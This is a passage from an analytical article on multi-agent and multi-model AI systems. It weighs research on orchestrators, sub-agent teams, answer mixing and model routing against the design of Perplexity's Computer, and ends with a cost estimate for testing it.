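Coordination also takes more turns as a team grows. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, and a team with an orchestrator took 27.7. The researchers fitted this formula for the number of turns T with n agents:

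T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

For ten agents, the formula gives about 157 turns, nearly 22 times as many as the single agent took. That is probably more than the ten sub-agents Moore saw in Computer would need, because the formula combines different designs, including ones in which agents talk to one another. Ten agents that all talk to one another need 45 connections, while ten sub-agents that report only to an orchestrator need ten.

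### Teams with a larger budget

Fixing the budget is the right way to measure efficiency, but it may understate what a team can do. Someone preparing a major investment may gladly pay ten times as much for a better report.

The research system that Anthropic described in June 2025 did not have that limit. Claude Opus 4 led a group of Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents, and the team outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 percent in Anthropic's internal tests, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*. This is a relative gain, so it could mean a rise from 40 to 76 percent or from 10 to 19 percent. A language model graded the answers for accuracy, source quality and tool use.

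The team used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. That figure doesn't show how many more tokens the team used than the single agent, which also ran searches and read pages. ZenML's *Building production multi agent research systems with Claude* reports that token use explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore have come from using more tokens. Testing this would require a comparison with a single Opus agent given the same number of tokens, which is missing.

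However, a single agent might not be able to use that many tokens well, because its context window fills up and compaction removes details. Ten sub-agents have ten separate windows, so they can read far more before they need compaction. Dividing the work can therefore make a larger token budget useful, even if it brings little benefit when the team uses the same number of tokens as a single agent.

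In *Anthropic*, a blog post about Anthropic's multi-agent research system, Willison (2025) described being sceptical of such designs, because one careful prompt to a leading model was usually enough, until Anthropic's account changed his mind. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System*, also a favourable account, describes the approach as less effective for closely connected work such as coding.

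The result supports dividing research among agents, which is consistent with the gain on the finance test. It isn't evidence for combining models from several companies, because Anthropic made every model in the team. The sub-agents ran on a weaker model than the single agent that the team beat.

### Images, sound and video

Computer needs separate models to make images and video, but one company could supply all the models it needs. Google, for example, offers Gemini for text, Nano Banana for images and Veo for video.

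*Orchestra-o1* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an orchestrator understands several media, which is a separate task from producing them. The questions came from OmniGAIA, a set that involves text, images, audio and video. One question included an audio clip and a photograph. One sub-agent found from the clip that an equinox fell at 7:49 in the morning on 23 September, and another recognised the astronomical clock in Prague in the photograph. The orchestrator combined the two facts to convert the local time to 5:49 UTC.

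| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 as a single agent with the same tools | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro as a single agent | 62.5% |
| GPT-5 as orchestrator in AOrchestra | 40.0% |
| GPT-5 as orchestrator in Orchestra-o1 | 72.8% |

The first and last rows differ by 18.9 points with the same main model and tools. This is good evidence for Orchestra-o1's way of organising the work, but the experiment didn't fix the budget. The orchestrator could delegate up to ten times, and each sub-agent could take up to 30 steps. It could also choose different models for the sub-agents, so some of the gain may come from mixing models.

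AOrchestra with GPT-5 as its coordinator scored lower than GPT-5 alone, so orchestration methods should not all be treated as the same. AOrchestra ran sub-agents one after another and may have had a weaker set of tools, whereas Orchestra-o1 runs independent subtasks at the same time.

Zhang and colleagues also prove mathematically that an orchestrator with specialised sub-agents can have more information about the answer than one model that handles everything. The proof assumes that each specialist finds at least as much relevant information as the single model would, and that the orchestrator combines their findings without losing any information. The second assumption often fails in practice, as the experiments on compressed handoff notes showed.

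### Mixing several answers to one question

The simplest way to mix models is to give them all the same question and have another model combine the answers. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) reported that a mixture of open models beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following instructions. Either the variety of models or the number of answers could explain the result, because the mixture had several answers to work with while GPT-4o gave only one.

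Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, separated the two by taking six answers from a single model. The same model combined the answers in both groups. The score is how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the combined answer to a reference answer, adjusted for length.

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Best of the six models, one answer | 53.1% |
| Six different models, one answer each | 59.1% |
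| Best of the six models, six answers | 65.7% |

Using more answers helped, but the score was 6.6 points lower when they came from different models than when they all came from the best one. The other five models scored between 25.4 and 43.9 percent alone, so their answers lowered the quality of the combining model's input.

The researchers then measured this trade-off on three tests with a simple formula:

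score = α × quality + β × diversity + constant

Quality is the average accuracy of the models, and diversity is how much their answers differ. With both on a comparable scale, the weight on quality (α) ranged from 2.6 to 4.7 and the weight on diversity (β) from 1.4 to 2.8. Both helped, but quality mattered more on every test. A further experiment combined 30 answers from one model and then added a second model. An equally good second model raised accuracy by about two points, while one that was five points weaker lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

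These results apply more directly to Model Council, where three models answer the same question, than to Computer. Those three models are probably closer in strength than the six in this experiment, which makes mixing their answers more promising. A fair test would still compare the council with three answers from its best model.

### Sending each task to one model

Computer's routing is closer to another experiment by Li and colleagues. They used three small models: one general, one for code and one for mathematics. The table gives the models' accuracy on a test in each field. The average for taking one answer from the model suited to each test can be calculated from the models' individual scores.

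| System | General knowledge | Code | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model for everything | 60.9% | 49.5% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| Best mixture, six answers | 65.8% | 47.0% | 67.3% | 60.0% |
| Right specialist, one answer | 66.2% | 49.5% | 69.6% | 61.7% |
| Right specialist, six answers | 69.0% | 52.6% | 69.8% | 63.8% |

The coding model had the best average of the three, so it is the fair single model to compare against. Sending each question to the right specialist scored seven points higher. One answer from that specialist also beat the best mixture of six answers, so choosing one model worked better than blending several.

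This is the clearest controlled support for the idea behind Computer's routing, but the conditions were unusually favourable. One of the models had special training in mathematics and beat the others on that test by nearly 16 points. The researchers also knew the subject of every question, while Computer's orchestrator has to infer what a subtask needs.

Leading models were much more alike in the office tasks. These are the results for single agents with a command line:

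| Model | ServiceNow | GitLab | ERPNext | All tasks | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.1% | 80.2% | 76.8% | 78.7% | $1.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.5% | 79.8% | 73.9% | 77.5% | $0.09 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.0% | 71.3% | 70.0% | 73.5% | $0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.6% | 76.5% | 67.6% | 72.7% | $0.56 |

Opus came first on every platform, so choosing the best model for each platform would mean always choosing Opus, with no gain in the success rate. When the agents worked through a web browser instead, Gemini did best on GitLab and Opus did best on the other two platforms. Sending the GitLab tasks to Gemini and the rest to Opus would have raised the overall score from 79.9 to 80.6 percent, a difference well within the margin of error.

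With the command line, Gemini completed nearly as many tasks as Opus for about 7 percent of the cost. This suggests that routing among leading models mainly saves money rather than improving quality, at least in this kind of work. But the three platforms may be too similar to show whether any model is especially good at one type of task, and models could differ more between writing, coding and research.

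Price was also a poor guide to quality in the office tasks, where Gemini cost the least and came second. Orchestra-o1's instructions to its orchestrator describe more expensive models as generally more capable, but an orchestrator would do better to choose models by their results on similar tasks.

### Weaker models in a team

Routing can also save money by giving some work to weaker models, but this can lower performance. Kim, Gu and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on the web research test. Those with an orchestrator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams using only the strong model. Mixed teams that debated did two points better, though the researchers attribute most of this to the stronger model. Because the mixed teams included weaker models, the lower scores don't show that equally strong models from different companies work badly together.

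In all three companies' model families, teams with a weak orchestrator and strong sub-agents did better than teams with the reverse. With Anthropic's models, they even did better than teams in which every agent was strong, scoring 42 percent compared with 32 percent. That result is surprising and comes from one test, so it is a poor reason to prefer a weak orchestrator.

Overall, the results suggest that Perplexity's cheaper GLM orchestrator could work well, because it can still give subtasks to stronger models. There is less support for the opposite arrangement, in which an expensive orchestrator gives difficult research to cheap sub-agents. Anthropic's research system did well with that arrangement, but its Sonnet 4 sub-agents were strong models themselves.

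### Do different models fail on different tasks?

A second model helps most when it succeeds on tasks the first one fails. Suppose two models each complete 80 percent of a set of tasks. If their failures are independent, at least one succeeds on 96 percent of the tasks. If the second model also fails on 60 percent of the tasks the first one fails, the figure falls to 88 percent. If they always fail on the same tasks, the figure is 80 percent, the same as for one model.

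Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models often make the same mistakes, and that this overlap is greater among more accurate models. A high average score therefore isn't enough to make a model useful to a team.

Different tools can also make agents succeed on different tasks. On ServiceNow, Bechard and colleagues compared two agents that both ran on Sonnet 4.6, one with a command line and the other with a web browser. The command-line agent completed 55 tasks that the browser agent didn't, and the browser agent completed 51 that the command-line agent didn't. At least one succeeded on 89.1 percent of the tasks, although neither exceeded 74 percent alone. Some of that difference is luck, because the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

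To reach that 89.1 percent, a system has to pick the right agent in advance or recognise the right result afterwards. The researchers gave one agent both sets of tools and let it choose. With Sonnet, it completed 72.1 percent of the ServiceNow tasks, slightly fewer than either original agent. With Opus, it completed 83.0 percent, 3.9 points more than Opus with only a command line. The stronger model appears to have chosen its tools better. Similarly, Computer's orchestrator benefits from having more good models only to the extent that it can choose well among them.

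### What a test of Computer would involve

None of these experiments includes Computer. The newest models in them are from early 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger ones since. The findings about how work divides are more likely to last than the model rankings, because a step that needs an earlier result has to wait for it whichever model runs it.

Computer would allow a more direct test of mixing models, because users can assign subtasks to particular models. A tester could run the same requests twice, once with Computer's normal routing and once with a single leading model for every text subtask. Image and video work would stay with the usual models both times. The tester would also need to record the credits each version used, since one might do better by using more.

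The test would have to be fairly large. If both versions succeed about 80 percent of the time, detecting a four-point difference takes roughly 800 requests for each version, treating the two sets of results as independent. At $6.50 each, the middle of Perplexity's range for complex tasks, the 1,600 runs would cost $10,400. Grading the results would take longer than running the requests, about 400 hours if people spent 15 minutes on each result without knowing which version produced it.
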